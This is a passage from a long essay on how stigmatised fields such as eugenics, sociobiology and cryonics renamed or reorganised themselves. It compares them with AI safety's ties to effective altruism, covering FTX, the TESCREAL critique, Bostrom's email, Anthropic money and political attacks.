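Muehlhauser's sequence also comes from two failures, and failures alone cannot show that shared habits caused them. His own report describes a field that shared one of those habits, scorn for its neighbours, and still succeeded. Advocates of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, were openly scornful of traditional legal scholarship. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago's law school, recalled that scholars such as Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles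 explaining why everyone in it was completely wrong. Yet by the 1980s the subject was becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship. Its advocates had arguments that other lawyers could use at once. They also ran seminars for law professors and judges, and the conservative John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at elite law schools. A field with useful results and wealthy backers can evidently succeed despite being rude to its neighbours.

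The history of bioethics is better evidence that an established profession can hold a newcomer back. Muehlhauser quotes a 2013 history by Robert Baker, who argues that the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience for most of the twentieth century. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers took over the subject. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84 per cent required one in medical ethics or bioethics. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists remained "second-tier authorities". Bioethics was no less plausible in Europe, so plausibility cannot explain the difference. But this case differs from that of cryonics, because the European doctors wanted to keep bioethics within their profession, while cryobiologists wanted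 to get rid of cryonics.

Implausibility probably explains most of the slow growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but its effect is hard to separate completely from that of reputational damage. Cryobiologists were best able to find out how much damage freezing does and whether anyone could prevent it, but those who took an interest in cryonics risked their standing. Their ordinary research could be sound even if reviving the dead is impossible. If the cryonicist's account is accurate, their societies penalised them anyway, much as other scientists penalised the former collaborators of fraudsters.

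## New names and new purposes: after eugenics and sociobiology

Cryobiologists protected their reputation by keeping cryonicists out of their societies. Geneticists could not deal with eugenics in the same way, because leading geneticists had supported it and some of them ran the societies. But they could rename their societies, journals and departments, much as the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025.

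A new name can hide that little else has changed, or it can accurately describe work that now involves different people, questions, methods or aims. The histories of eugenics and sociobiology include both kinds of renaming, sometimes in a single organisation.

### Eugenics organisations lose their names

The biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, as part of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Its staff surveyed families and drew up pedigrees to trace the inheritance of alcoholism, criminality and "feeblemindedness". Harry Laughlin, later the Pioneer Fund's first president, was the office's superintendent. According to the American Society of Human Genetics, the office closed in 1939 after a Carnegie committee found that its research relied too heavily on anecdotes.

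Some eugenicists had already tried to drop the word "eugenics". In a notice to its members, the Eugenics Research Association (1938) called a vote on renaming itself the Association for Research in Human Heredity. Its directors had been considering the new name for some time and thought it would increase the association's "future usefulness". The association also asked members to vote on raising the number of directors from nine to fifteen and making the by-laws easier to amend, but not on what they should study.

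At University College London, the work changed before the name did. Lionel Penrose, a geneticist who had trained as a doctor, became Galton Professor of Eugenics there in 1945. He detested the title. He had spent much of the 1930s studying patients with mental disabilities at an institution in Colchester and concluded that their conditions had many causes, both genetic and environmental. He thought the practical purpose of genetics was to treat and prevent disease. By 1951 the leaders of Britain's Eugenics Society considered his public statements "just about our most serious problem".

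Penrose also inherited a journal, Annals of Eugenics, which the statistician Karl Pearson had founded in 1925 for the "Scientific Study of Racial Problems". In 1954 Penrose renamed it Annals of Human Genetics, explaining that for some years it had published almost nothing but human genetics. Renaming the department took longer, because its name was tied to the terms of Francis Galton's bequest and the legal complications horrified university administrators. By 1963 he was head of the renamed Department of Human Genetics and Biometry. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* describes how his laboratory had meanwhile moved from pedigrees and statistical surveys to medical and biological experiments.

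Penrose kept some of the old methods. R. A. Fisher, his predecessor in the chair, had worked out how to divide the variation in a trait into genetic and other parts, and had used the result to argue that the environment mattered little. Penrose applied the same mathematics to mental disability. He pointed out that siblings resemble one another partly because they share a home, so the genetic part was probably smaller than eugenicists believed. If so, a slightly better environment could easily outweigh, within one generation, any harm from less able people having more children. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* observes that Penrose was using against eugenics a statistical tool that Fisher had built partly to support it.

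The American Eugenics Society started a journal called Eugenics Quarterly in 1954, the same year Penrose removed the word "eugenics" from his journal's title. The publisher's *List of issues* page shows that Eugenics Quarterly became Social Biology in 1969 and Biodemography and Social Biology in 2008. The society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972, and later the Society for Biodemography and Social Biology.

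The society's membership had changed long before. In the 1930s it had 1,260 members, most of them from prominent, wealthy families with no scientific background. It sent exhibitions to county fairs and ran "Fitter Family" competitions there. By the 1960s it had about 400 members, who came from science and medicine and were interested in how human populations evolve. It is harder to say whether the society's purpose had changed as much, because the man who directed the transition deliberately avoided discussing it openly.

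### Frederick Osborn's strategy

That man was Frederick Osborn, who had also signed the 1938 notice as the association's president. He was rich and had taught himself about population. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) draws on Osborn's correspondence and describes what he did as managing stigma, in Goffman's sense. Osborn admitted some things about eugenics and concealed others.

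In public he accused earlier eugenicists of "false science", and in 1943 he welcomed the decline of any eugenics that preached the genetic superiority of certain social classes. Time's *Eugenics for Democracy*, written while the Nazis were still in power, presented him as a leader of a new eugenics that took the environment seriously. He also told his colleagues not to call themselves scientists, because that would antagonise the specialists whose help they needed.

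Osborn said less about the aims he had kept. He and his allies still assumed that people who did badly in life had, on average, worse genes. Demographers' surveys showed that poorer couples often had more children than they wanted. If these couples could get contraception, they would have fewer children, and the next generation would have a larger share of what Osborn considered good genes. This could be done without sterilising people, declaring them inferior or even using the word "eugenics" with them.

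Contraception could reduce the share of children born to poor couples. Suppose half of all couples are poor and have four children each, one of them unwanted, while the other half have two each. The poor couples then produce two thirds of the next generation. If contraception prevents the unwanted births, their share falls to 60 per cent. But this improves the population's genes only if poverty is a sign of bad genes, the assumption Penrose had attacked.

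Osborn was well placed to carry out the plan. As a trustee of several foundations, he did much to build up American demography. From 1952 to 1959 he was vice-president and then president of the Population Council, the leading American organisation for population research. He also secured some money there for fellowships and training in medical genetics. Most of the demographers he supported wanted to slow population growth for economic reasons. Many poor women wanted contraception, and the programme's benefits to them did not depend on what Osborn thought about their genes. But a national survey in 1965 classed a fifth of white births and a third of black births as unwanted, so a programme to prevent unwanted births would affect black families most. The demographer Judith Blake warned in 1969 that opponents would call it genocide.

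In the 1960s Osborn recruited eminent scientists. With the Population Council's support, the American Eugenics Society held five conferences on genetics and demography at Princeton between 1964 and 1969. Theodosius Dobzhansky, an opponent of racism who helped found behavioural genetics, was one of the society's directors from 1964 to 1973. Richard Lewontin, who later signed the 1975 letter comparing Wilson's book to eugenic theories, was also one of its leaders.

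They had not joined to bring back the old eugenics. Dobzhansky believed that a population needs genetic variety to adapt, so there could be no ideal human type to breed towards. He thought equal opportunity was good for biology as well as society because it let people use whatever talents they had inherited. This change in theory ruled out much of what Davenport and Laughlin had wanted. Even so, Dobzhansky complained that technologically advanced societies left reproduction largely to people with "mediocre to inferior qualifications for parenthood".

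Osborn's private opinions differed from his public ones. In 1954 he wrote a "Eugenics Credo" in which he worried that racial mixing would endanger human evolution. He refused to publish it, partly because he feared what Dobzhansky and L. C. Dunn would think. In the 1960s the society distanced itself from the geneticist Hermann Muller, who wanted couples to have children with sperm from outstanding men. But Osborn had taken part in private meetings about such a scheme, and he assured a colleague in 1968 that there would be "no mention of 'superiority'".

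Osborn had not yet given up on the word "eugenics". He subtitled *The future of human heredity* (Osborn, 1968) "an introduction to eugenics in modern society", and Dobzhansky wrote in the preface that Osborn would make the name of eugenics "respectable again". William Shockley, and then Jensen's article on race and IQ, made that impossible. Shockley, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, had begun in 1966 to campaign under the name of eugenics against the birth rate of black Americans. Osborn wrote to him that he was "setting back the course of studies which bear on eugenic problems", but Shockley enjoyed the notoriety and compared himself to Galileo.

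In 1972 the society's members voted 94 to 15 for the new name. The officers kept legal control of the old one so that racists could not use it, and Osborn told his son that it would stay "in deep freeze until someone trustworthy comes along". When the sociologists Markle and Fox argued that the change was public relations, Osborn replied that it reflected scientists' new understanding that genetic and cultural change were inseparable. He also called voluntary birth control one of the "great eugenic advances of our time", and said that promoting it for eugenic reasons would have held it back. Ramsden does not say which side was right, but Osborn's reply conceded much of the accusation.

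### Human genetics becomes a medical science

Human geneticists could justify their work by helping families with inherited diseases, without having to persuade anyone that poverty was inherited. A disease is usually easier to define than intelligence or good character, and people who have one generally want it treated.

Genetic counselling shows how the new purpose differed from that of eugenics. Some disorders appear only in children who inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. If a healthy couple has one such child, both parents are normally carriers, and each later child has a one in four chance of the disorder. A eugenicist would ask how to make the disorder rarer in the population, whereas a counsellor can explain the risk and let the couple decide whether to have another child.

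Research on disease genes also weakened the belief that the effects of heredity cannot be changed. Children with phenylketonuria, or PKU, have a single faulty gene that leaves them unable to properly break down a component of protein, which then builds up and damages the brain. A special diet begun soon after birth prevents most of the damage. Penrose had worked on the condition in the 1930s, and by the 1960s American states required hospitals to test newborns for it. Sickle cell anaemia posed a different problem for eugenicists. A person with two copies of the gene becomes seriously ill, but one copy gives some protection against malaria, so removing the gene from a population could do harm as well as good.

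Medicine therefore gave geneticists patients, clinics and a good justification for their science. Some of them were also involved in eugenics. Sheldon Reed, who developed genetic counselling at the Dight Institute, held office in the American Eugenics Society. Claude Nash Herndon, a president of the American Society of Human Genetics, performed some of the involuntary operations in North Carolina's sterilisation programme, which sterilised about 7,600 people in all. In the 1960s, black women made up 60 per cent of those the state sterilised against their will. Herndon also campaigned for the genetics society to name its highest award after his mentor William Allan, who considered disabled people an economic burden.

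Not every geneticist who disliked the word "eugenics" rejected its aims. In 1953 Osborn invited James Neel, perhaps the leading human geneticist in the country, to join the eugenics society. Neel declined because of the word's connotations and because he thought it was too early to act, but added that he did "not question the objectives of the Society".

The best evidence that the old purpose survived inside medicine is how researchers judged the success of genetic counselling. Resta and Paul point out in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* that until the 1980s, most studies of whether counselling worked measured its effect on the number of disabled children born or on couples' decisions about having children. If the aim had only been to inform people, the studies would have tested whether couples understood their risks. By the measures they used, a couple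 who understood their risks perfectly and decided to have another child could count as a failure. Robert Resta is a retired genetic counsellor, so this criticism comes from within the profession.

Genetic screening for medical purposes could also lead to discrimination. In 1972 Congress funded sickle cell screening, and states passed their own laws, many of which failed to distinguish healthy carriers from people who had the disease. Carriers lost jobs and insurance. The physician James Bowman, who ran a sickle cell centre in Chicago, warned that such laws could revive the "misadventures and racism of eugenics movements". The chemist Linus Pauling, who had helped to explain the disease, proposed marking carriers' foreheads.

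### The 2023 apology and its critics

The American Society of Human Genetics examined this history only after the protests over racial injustice in 2020. In a report published on 24 January 2023, it found that nine of its presidents had been directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society before 1972. Three of them, Laurence Snyder, Clarence Oliver and Bentley Glass, held leading positions in both societies at once. The two societies held a joint symposium on genetics and intelligence in 1953.

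People could hold office in the eugenics society without sharing its worst ideas. Most of the nine served while Osborn was moving the society away from claims about race and class, and Glass supported desegregation. But several early presidents of the genetics society had advocated sterilisation. Franz Kallmann, president in 1952, wanted compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and for their relatives without symptoms.

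The American Society of Human Genetics found no evidence that it had promoted eugenics as an organisation or ever tried to keep eugenicists out. It also criticised its own silence. After Jensen's article appeared, its committee on social issues decided against a public rebuttal because members "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". The committee had turned to newborn screening and prenatal diagnosis, where geneticists had expertise that officials needed. This was sensible for a medical society, but the new purpose gave members a reason to avoid the subject that most troubled the public.

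In 2023, the board of the American Society of Human Genetics apologised for leaders who had promoted "eugenic ideals that resulted in harms", and for its own "reticence and silence" when others misused genetics (*ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research*). It promised to teach more about fairness in its training programmes and journals, and took individual names off its awards while it reviewed them. Sarah Tishkoff, a geneticist who had advised on the society's report, called the apology "a long time coming", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*. The historian Erik Peterson called the report a "great first step" and hoped the society would press universities to teach this history in genetics programmes.

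Resta and the historian Diane Paul welcomed the effort but thought much of the history was outdated and too simple. They objected most to how the report treated Muller, the society's first president, whom it quotes only as a critic of eugenics. Like many of his colleagues, Muller was also a eugenicist. In a 1932 speech he attacked the racism and class prejudice of the American movement, but he also said it was "unquestionable" that "imbeciles should be sterilized". In his 1949 address to the genetics society, he proposed that the 3 per cent of people with the most harmful mutations should voluntarily have no children.

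Resta and Paul also found errors that affect present-day politics. The report lists abortion among the policies that eugenicists promoted, a claim popular with opponents of abortion. But American eugenicists said little about abortion, and the eugenics society's 1926 catechism called it murder. Resta and Paul also asked why the apology had taken so long, since historians had documented the society's links to eugenics for more than thirty years. The report does not address this. Perhaps the medical turn had worked so well that few members felt any connection with the eugenicists, but nobody has shown that this explains the delay.

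### Did Nazi crimes end eugenics?

According to the society's report, public support for eugenics collapsed after the Second World War, when people learned how American sterilisation laws had inspired the Nazis. Resta and Paul say historians have become increasingly sceptical of this story.

Eugenics faced criticism and political setbacks well before the Holocaust. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl called it a "mingled mess" of bad social science and prejudice. Britain's parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931. The vote on renaming the Eugenics Research Association took place before the war, and the Carnegie committee that examined the Eugenics Record Office objected to the office's evidence. Embarrassment about the Nazis may have contributed to some of this, since Germany passed its sterilisation law in 1933, but these events came too early to be a response to the death camps.

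Eugenics also lasted well beyond 1945. North Carolina sterilised more people after the war than before it. Prominent scientists, including Francis Crick, Julian Huxley and Peter Medawar, continued to argue into the 1960s and 1970s that society needed to control human reproduction. In addition to older reasons, they now cited the mutations caused by radiation from weapons and medicine, and doctors' success in saving people who would once have died before they could have children. *The Bare Replacement*, which draws on the papers of the eugenics society and of the geneticist Curt Stern, argues that geneticists and bioethicists supported a wide range of eugenic practices up to the Human Genome Project. *Textbook History* examined 126 American biology textbooks published between 1904 and 1973 and found that eugenics survived in them much longer than people commonly assume.

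The American Eugenics Society chose the word "eugenics" for a new journal in 1954 and kept it in its own name until 1972, 27 years after the war ended. These dates also fit poorly with the usual story that news of the Nazi camps made the word unusable, since organisations should then have dropped it soon after 1945. The society changed its name within a few years of Shockley and Jensen making race and IQ a live political issue in the United States.

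Still, the war had an effect. The founding of a human genetics society in 1948 was controversial because of eugenics. Demographers who had once worked closely with eugenicists began to describe population "quality" as an unscientific subject and one for biologists. Paul writes in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* that eugenics had lost its scientific status by the 1950s.

These findings are compatible, because historians use the word "eugenics" to mean different things. Eugenics was weak as a science by the late 1930s and shrank as a mass movement soon afterwards. Sterilisation continued for decades, as did the hope of improving human heredity. If prenatal testing that parents freely choose also counts as eugenics, it never ended. The Nazis' main effect was to make the word damaging to use, and even that happened slowly enough for Osborn to spend thirty years trying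 to save it.

### What became of sociobiology

Most animal researchers adopted the name behavioural ecology, the title of a 1978 textbook edited by John Krebs and Nicholas Davies. The timing suggests that these researchers wanted to escape the quarrel over Wilson's book, though the British zoologists who had resented his label had reason to prefer another name anyway.

Behavioural ecologists also differed in method from ethologists, the previous generation of scientists who studied animal behaviour. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen had listed four questions one could ask about any behaviour: what triggers it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it arose in the animal's ancestors. Behavioural ecologists concentrated on the third. In 1984 Alan Grafen defended this as a gamble he called the "phenotypic gambit". He argued that working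 out the genetics and development of a behaviour can take many years, so researchers should model its evolution as if the genetics were simple and expect to be roughly right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behavioural ecologists later became less willing to explain a behaviour by natural selection without studying how it develops. Great reed warblers, for example, have to learn what their own eggs look like, and the way they learn limits how reliably they can recognise the eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. A researcher who ignored this learning might expect natural selection to have made the warblers excellent at spotting cuckoo eggs, and would misunderstand their behaviour. This change in method came years after the change of name and had nothing to do with politics.

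Evolutionary research on human behaviour split into several fields, which disagree on substance as well as names. Human behavioural ecologists, many of them anthropologists, study what people do, and expect them to adjust their behaviour to local conditions in ways that generally help them have surviving children. Evolutionary psychologists study mental mechanisms that evolved in the past and may work badly now. Dual inheritance theorists treat culture as a second system of inheritance that evolves alongside genes.

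An evolutionary psychologist could explain the human liking for sugar as a taste that helped our ancestors find ripe fruit and now makes people ill because sugar has become cheap. A human behavioural ecologist would be more interested in how people choose foods when the benefits and drawbacks differ from place to place. A dual inheritance theorist might look at whether people copy the diet of successful neighbours, in which case an unhealthy habit could spread without any genetic change. These explanations can be combined, but testing them requires different evidence, such as psychological experiments, records of what people eat, or studies of who learns from whom.

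The theoretical differences are therefore real, and they developed over time, partly along the boundaries between university departments. All three groups kept Wilson's starting point of looking for ways natural selection might have shaped behaviour. Human behavioural ecology is the closest to what he proposed, and people still call it sociobiology more often than the other two. An anthropologist who rejects Wilson's label and studies why people choose large or small families is closer to his approach than the new name suggests.

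Two journals show that the acceptability of the word "sociobiology" depended on whether the research was about animals or people. Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology, which mainly publishes research on animals, began in 1976, at the height of the dispute, and has kept its name. Ethology and Sociobiology, the journal that rejected Rushton's paper on race, became Evolution and Human Behavior in 1997. The animal journal's unchanged name suggests that the word was not intolerable in itself. The comparison is imperfect, because the new title also better described a journal that had come to concentrate on people.

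### When a new name works

The clearest successes are human genetics at UCL and behavioural ecology. In both, outsiders could tell from the name what researchers were doing, and the work no longer included the claims that had caused the most anger. Penrose's laboratory was not trying to improve the race, and behavioural ecologists who studied wasps had no theory of sex roles to defend.

Evolutionary psychologists had real differences with Wilson, but they continued to make claims about men, women and human nature, and critics of sociobiology began to criticize them too. In 2000 Stephen Jay Gould, who had signed the 1975 letter against Wilson, contributed to *Alas, Poor Darwin*, a collection of essays against evolutionary psychology. He and the other contributors again objected to untested stories about adaptation. The objection was reasonable where evolutionary psychologists had not tested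 their stories, even though they worked in a different discipline from Wilson.

Critics also accused the population control movement of eugenics. Science for the People's *The Work of Raymond Pearl* argues that the movement seemed different but kept the old ideology of the wealthy controlling how many children the poor had. Osborn's letters show that this fairly described at least one very influential man. But the charge was unfair to the demographers who supported family planning to reduce poverty or let women choose, some of whom had spent years trying to keep eugenics out of their science.

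Such accusations can spread to almost anyone in a field with this kind of past. In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney accused Neel of serious misconduct in research among the Yanomami people of the Amazon, and made Neel's links with eugenics central to his case. But Neel had refused to join the eugenics society and had long disputed Muller's theories. Diane Paul and the philosopher John Beatty replied that Tierney's standard would make even the anthropologist Franz Boas, a famous opponent of scientific racism, a eugenicist.

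Penrose was much less exposed to this kind of attack, because he had criticised eugenics in print for twenty years before he removed the word from his journal's title. Historians have found much the same opinions in his papers. Osborn had good arguments for voluntary family planning, and some of the scientists around him had changed their minds about heredity. But he had written that he was pursuing eugenic aims without naming them, and once historians could read his letters, it became harder to believe anyone else in the movement who said that it had new aims under an old name.

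## What AI safety has been associated with, and by whom

Many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, likens the change to a tidal wave. It explains that people who want to build large organisations and political alliances find a niche ideology inconvenient. To a hostile reader, this looks like Frederick Osborn's strategy of keeping the aims of eugenics but dropping the word. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) replies that AI safety really is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who came because of AI.

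AI safety and effective altruism still share donors, staff and a history, so critics hold AI safety responsible for what effective altruists have done. Some of the charges concern conduct or money, such as who paid whom or who knew about a fraud, and can be settled with documents and witnesses. Others are stigma by association, which researchers cannot rebut by pointing to their own records.

### Shared money and people

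In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. They and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The effective altruism movement's early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals. Effective altruists choose among causes by asking how many people a problem affects, whether anyone else is working on it and whether the work does any good.

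Some people worried about AI before effective altruism existed, but the movement's way of calculating how much good a donation does made their cause attractive. Suppose a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200 people. If the same amount of money lowered the risk of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. "Longtermists", who give great weight to future generations, estimate a far larger benefit. The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of extinction, whereas a charity can test bed nets in a trial. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with appeals about global poverty and then steering them towards AI.

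Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The movement also supplied people through its career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, which encouraged idealistic graduates to take jobs at the leading AI companies and influence them from inside.

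Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. He told AFP that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026).

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was once effective altruism's most famous donor. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of longtermism's harshest critics, tells the story in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", which means taking a lucrative job to donate the income. Bankman-Fried worked in finance, then briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, before making a fortune in cryptocurrency.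 FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

AI safety had direct links to Bankman-Fried's money. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, made grants to people and groups working on risks from AI, and his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold that stake.

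The evidence suggests that leaders of the effective altruism movement were careless about the character of Sam Bankman-Fried, a rich supporter, but did not take part in his fraud. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that his former colleagues had warned several of them years earlier that he was untrustworthy. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. That finding calls for some caution because the charity was the firm's client, but prosecutors charged only Bankman-Fried and people who worked with him at his companies. Effective Ventures also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, equal to what the charity had received from FTX in 2022.

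Critics also argue that the movement's ethics encouraged the fraud, because someone who counts only consequences can justify stealing for a good enough cause. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) writes that Bankman-Fried used the far future as an excuse for harming people in the present. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build artificial general intelligence, adds that it would be unfair to blame every effective altruist for this. MacAskill replied at the time that he had warned in print against doing harm for the sake of good results. Critics can fairly ask whether he stressed the warning enough when encouraging young people to get rich. But the theft has no bearing on whether language models deceive people, so a researcher who accepted a Future Fund grant to study such deception is in much the same position as the fraudsters' innocent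 co-authors in Hussinger and Pellens' study.

### The eugenics charge

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics and inspire both the people racing to build artificial general intelligence and many of those who warn against it.

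Critics who link AI safety to eugenics point partly to its intellectual history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a committed eugenicist and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Transhumanists hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits. In the 1990s, a group of transhumanists called extropians ran a mailing list whose members included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two founders of the study of AI risk. Longtermists later drew heavily on Bostrom's work.

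Gebru and Torres also argue that the newer movements resemble eugenics because both seek to improve humanity and place a very high value on intelligence. They recommend that engineers give up on general intelligence and build systems with a narrow purpose, which people can test properly.

In 2023, Torres and Gebru were using the acronym TESCREAL in talks and articles to group several ideologies into a single bundle. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that year that it lumped together people who disagree sharply and ignored transhumanists on the left.

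Intellectual descent from eugenics is, on its own, a weak argument against a field. Much of modern statistics comes from Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher, who were all eugenicists, and Lionel Penrose used Fisher's mathematics to argue against eugenics. The resemblance is more serious where critics can point to particular writings. Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to humanity included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less able people have more children, though he thought the process was too slow to matter. The paper is a legitimate reason to examine Bostrom's ideas about heredity, but a poor reason to suspect an engineer who tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which requires no opinion about who should have children.

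### Bostrom's email

In January 2023, Bostrom gave his critics stronger evidence when he published a message he had sent to the extropian list as a student in 1996. In it, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur while discussing how bluntly one should state offensive opinions. He published the message with an apology because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing messages.

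Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. But he wrote that he would let others with more knowledge debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Some readers concluded that he regretted the language more than the claim. Others thought he was being honest about the limits of his expertise, or that he had apologised enough for something he wrote at 23. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words within days. According to Bostrom, the University of Oxford later investigated and concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

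The email itself is undisputed, but people disagree over what it reveals about Bostrom and whether it should affect anyone else. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously. Two of its main ideas are that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and power. If both are true, even a system with a harmless-sounding goal might try to take control of whatever it needs. Critics can dispute either idea, but Bostrom's opinions about race have no bearing on whether the ideas are true.

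People in the movement also responded differently from the behavioural geneticists Panofsky studied, who defended one another. The movement's central organisation publicly criticised one of its most admired thinkers.

### Money from Anthropic

Effective altruism has extensive financial ties to Anthropic, and much of the information about them is public. Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed in the grant notice that Karnofsky was engaged to her and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. Staff have also moved between the organisations. Carlsmith (2025) announced a new job helping to design Claude's character in *Leaving Open Philanthropy,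 going to Anthropic*.

People disagree about whether Anthropic is part of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Torres calls it "basically an EA organization". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites Time's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, but notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

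The amount of money involved grew on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes new millionaires and billionaires on Anthropic's staff who are effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the same day in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead.

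The conflict of interest exists even if no one is greedy. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and has promised half to charity. If the government banned the company's next model and the share price halved, the employee's charities would lose $2.5 million. Even an employee who doesn't care about personal wealth would have a financial reason to oppose the ban, and so would the charities. If some of those charities test Anthropic's models or advise Congress, the public has good reason to ask who funds them.

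As with the Pioneer Fund, donors can influence a field without giving orders. Donors with Anthropic shares may prefer to fund groups that want to work with the company.

Some effective altruists make the same complaint. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a campaigner on the movement's forum gave up trying to persuade people on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader replied that they had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models. Another cited a survey in which only 5 per cent of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI. These replies show that the movement is divided, but the survey covered forum users, not the people who own the shares or decide on grants.

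This charge is more useful than most of the others because evidence could count against it. If the money influences these groups, those with Anthropic donors should judge its models more leniently than comparable groups without them, or oppose fewer rules that would restrict its rivals. Full disclosure of donors and shareholdings would let outsiders check for these differences.

### The charge of left-wing politics

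Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. They were mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of about 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) tries to show that such opinions affect the work. It notes that the head of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has supported open borders. It gives more space to Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board that the company could delay Donald Trump's posts by a week or make people pass a comprehension test before reading some of them. In 2023 OpenAI named him to a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The foundation predicts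 that people who policed social media will decide what AI systems may say.

Ovadya's proposals are on record, and someone who values free speech could reasonably object to their author setting rules for chatbots. But one adviser to a million-dollar programme is little evidence about a field where many people work on computer security and laboratory tests. The survey, moreover, was of effective altruists, not AI safety researchers. A movement of young graduates will often lean left whatever its subject, so the 70 per cent figure does not show that the movement's concern about AI comes from its politics.

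The foundation has a better argument about power. Some safety groups want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and it is sensible to ask who would appoint them, who could dismiss them and whether they could influence a model's political answers. Those questions would matter just as much whatever the evaluators' politics. The lawyer Preston Byrne also attacks the policies more than the people who propose them. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), he argues that there is no evidence AI will destroy humanity, and that strict regulation would bring "draconian" government control over speech and publication.

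AI safety advocates know how much a partisan label could hurt them. On 13 September 2026, Yudkowsky begged anyone with political influence to keep the issue from becoming "Democrat-polarized".

### The attack from Washington

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to make rules that suit it, such as safety tests that only large companies can afford. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed their warnings. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but did not think this excused them. He argued that if people who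 are worried about the technology build it, everyone else feels entitled to build it too.

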